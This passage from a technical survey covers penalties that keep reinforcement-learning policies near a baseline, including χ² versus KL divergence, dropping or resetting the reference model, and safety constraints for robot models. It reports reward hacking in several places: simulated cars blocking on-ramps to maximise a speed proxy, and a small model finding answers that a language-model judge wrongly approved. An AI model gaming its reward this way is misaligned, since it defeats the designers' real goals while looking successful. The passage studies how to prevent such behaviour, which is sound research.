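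The pessimistic imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which proves that requests for help become rare over time. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. An ensemble of models could approximate the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might omit the hypothesis that matters.

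This approach also needs a demonstrator who avoids the harm in question, which rules out the former racing driver.

### Changing the measure of distance

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, keep the pull toward the baseline but measure distance from it differently. They assume the designer's reward is a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is r in the situations the baseline visits, but may break down elsewhere. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times under ordinary driving. A learner that maximised average speed had its cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while other drivers waited indefinitely.

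Laidlaw and colleagues make two changes. First, they compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, instead of comparing only their choices in each situation. In a simulated diabetes task, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the actions but eventually leads to very different glucose levels.

The second change replaces the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which is the average under the learner of

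(learner's frequency / baseline's frequency) − 1

The χ² divergence penalises actions that are rare under the baseline much more heavily than the KL divergence does. Suppose a learner raises an action's probability to 50%. If the baseline takes that action 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 1.6 and the χ² divergence is 24. If the baseline takes it 0.01% of the time, the KL divergence rises only to 3.9, but the χ² divergence rises to about 2,500.

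With these changes, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) [ gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

where each gain is relative to the baseline and in units of that reward's standard deviation under the baseline. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the true reward must have improved if the proxy has improved by more than 0.6 standard deviations. With χ² = 24, the proxy has to improve by more than 2.9.

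They tested the penalties in five settings. The language-model task used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method:

| Task | Baseline | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
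| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the baseline on every task. The ordinary KL penalty prevented most of the damage, but on the pandemic and insulin tasks it barely improved on the baseline or fell slightly below it. The new penalty helped most on the insulin task and in the grid world. For the language model, which gives a single answer, comparing situations makes no difference, and the gain from χ² was within the variation between runs. Each penalty weight was also chosen by its true reward, which a designer with only a proxy couldn't do.

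The new measure would penalize the silent teacher's strategy more heavily, but it doesn't remove the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe, because it still measures distance from the imitator, which may give some probability to things the demonstrator would never do. The guarantee is also relative to the baseline, which may itself be dangerous.

### Dropping the penalty

The penalty limits how much training can improve a reference model that is often wrong. Suppose a model answers a type of mathematics problem correctly 10% of the time and earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. By the closed form for the best penalised policy, training can raise its accuracy to at most 23% with β = 1 and 99.96% with β = 0.1.

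To avoid this loss, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes CoKL, which penalises only changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers. The model can then stop giving wrong answers without a penalty while keeping its range of correct ones. In experiments, CoKL balanced learning new tasks and retaining old abilities better than existing penalties did.

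A designer could try the same idea with safe answers instead of correct ones, but this would work less well if some safe answers are much better than others. In the tractor example, it would preserve the baseline's tendency to follow the tractor twice as often as it waits, and that tendency caused the loss in reward.

Many developers of reasoning models have removed the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for long mathematical reasoning, drops it on the grounds that such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. The reward also checks only whether the final answer is right, which makes it harder to exploit than a reward model. *UloRL* (2025) follows *DAPO* in removing the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the developers of GLM-4.5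 and Olmo did the same for tasks with rule-based rewards.

*DAPO* dropped the penalty and raised a model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 50. The paper breaks this gain down into five changes, such as skipping problems that the model always or never solves, but dropping the penalty isn't one of them. Training can therefore succeed without a penalty, but the paper doesn't measure how much the penalty would have slowed it.

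*DAPO* still limits how much each update can change the policy. Its rule stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once that probability is 28% above its previous value. This limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually move from the reference model. A token with a probability of 1% could reach 50% after 16 increases of 28%.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that a model may stay fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty, because developers rarely train until the policy stops changing. But this offers little protection against a flawed reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. The small model eventually found answers that the judge wrongly approved, and its true performance collapsed.

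Image generators show a similar trade-off. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a weaker pull toward the initial model made training faster, but a stronger one typically produced better-looking images.

### Replacing the reference model during training

Developers can also keep the penalty and periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the learner. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training with a fixed reference model stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated penalty comes to dominate the objective. ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs, periodically resets the reference model and the optimiser's internal state so that learning can continue.

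*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same technique when training a model to give shorter answers. Without a penalty, the model could change too quickly, learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Regularly replacing the baseline allows the model to change a lot overall but discourages sudden changes.

Replacing the reference model has much the same effect as fading the pull. If training converges before each reset, the policy after n stages is proportional to π_B exp(nr/β). A single stage with a pull weight of β/n would produce the same policy. In the tractor example, with β = 1 and a new λ at each stage, the results are:

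| Stages | Overtake blind | Wait | Follow | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.896 | 0.004 | 0.817 |

Resetting the reference model can therefore recover nearly all the reward that would otherwise be lost to a harmful or mediocre one. Resets also weaken the protection against a flawed reward, because each new reference model may be further from the answers for which the reward is accurate. If the cost model is flawed too, λ may not correct the resulting harm.

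Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets might nevertheless reduce exploitation because flawed rewards often have sharp peaks, where a small change to an answer, such as different formatting, greatly raises its score. In their experiments, resets led to policies in flatter regions, where the reward was more accurate, and improved results on a summarisation task.

Replacing the KL penalty with a direct penalty on steep gradients improved results across the experiments, which covered human preferences, rule-based mathematics rewards and language-model judges. The theory covers only errors that create sharp peaks, so a reward that is wrong over a wide, flat region could still mislead the learner.

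### Robot models under a cost limit

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Like language models, they learn largely by imitation. SafeVLA, a 2025 method, retrains such a model with reinforcement learning and safety constraints.

*VLSA* (2025) credits this approach with improving safety but objects that it treats safety as a soft objective. The constraints shape the policy during training but are not enforced when the robot acts. *VLSA* instead adds a layer that enforces explicit safety constraints on the pretrained model's actions. This avoids retraining, but the model itself remains unsafe.

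*ShieldVLA* (2026) describes most existing methods as Lagrangian and finds that they often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. It instead learns to estimate from camera images which states are still safe, and trains the robot model to pursue reward in those states and to recover near unsafe ones. Reward and cost therefore don't compete in every state.

Across five sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, *ShieldVLA* reduced total safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. The tasks can therefore be completed with fewer violations than SafeVLA committed. During *ShieldVLA*'s training, another pretrained model assigns the safety costs by scoring what the cameras show against a written rubric. People don't have to label each step, but any danger the scoring model overlooks will be missing from the robot's training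 signal.

*SafeDojo* (2026) addresses the violations that occur while a robot model is learning. It trains the model using future safety costs that a video model predicts for each proposed action, so the robot can learn from some accidents without having them. As with SOOPER's simulated episodes, the protection depends on how accurate the predictions are in situations the training data don't cover.
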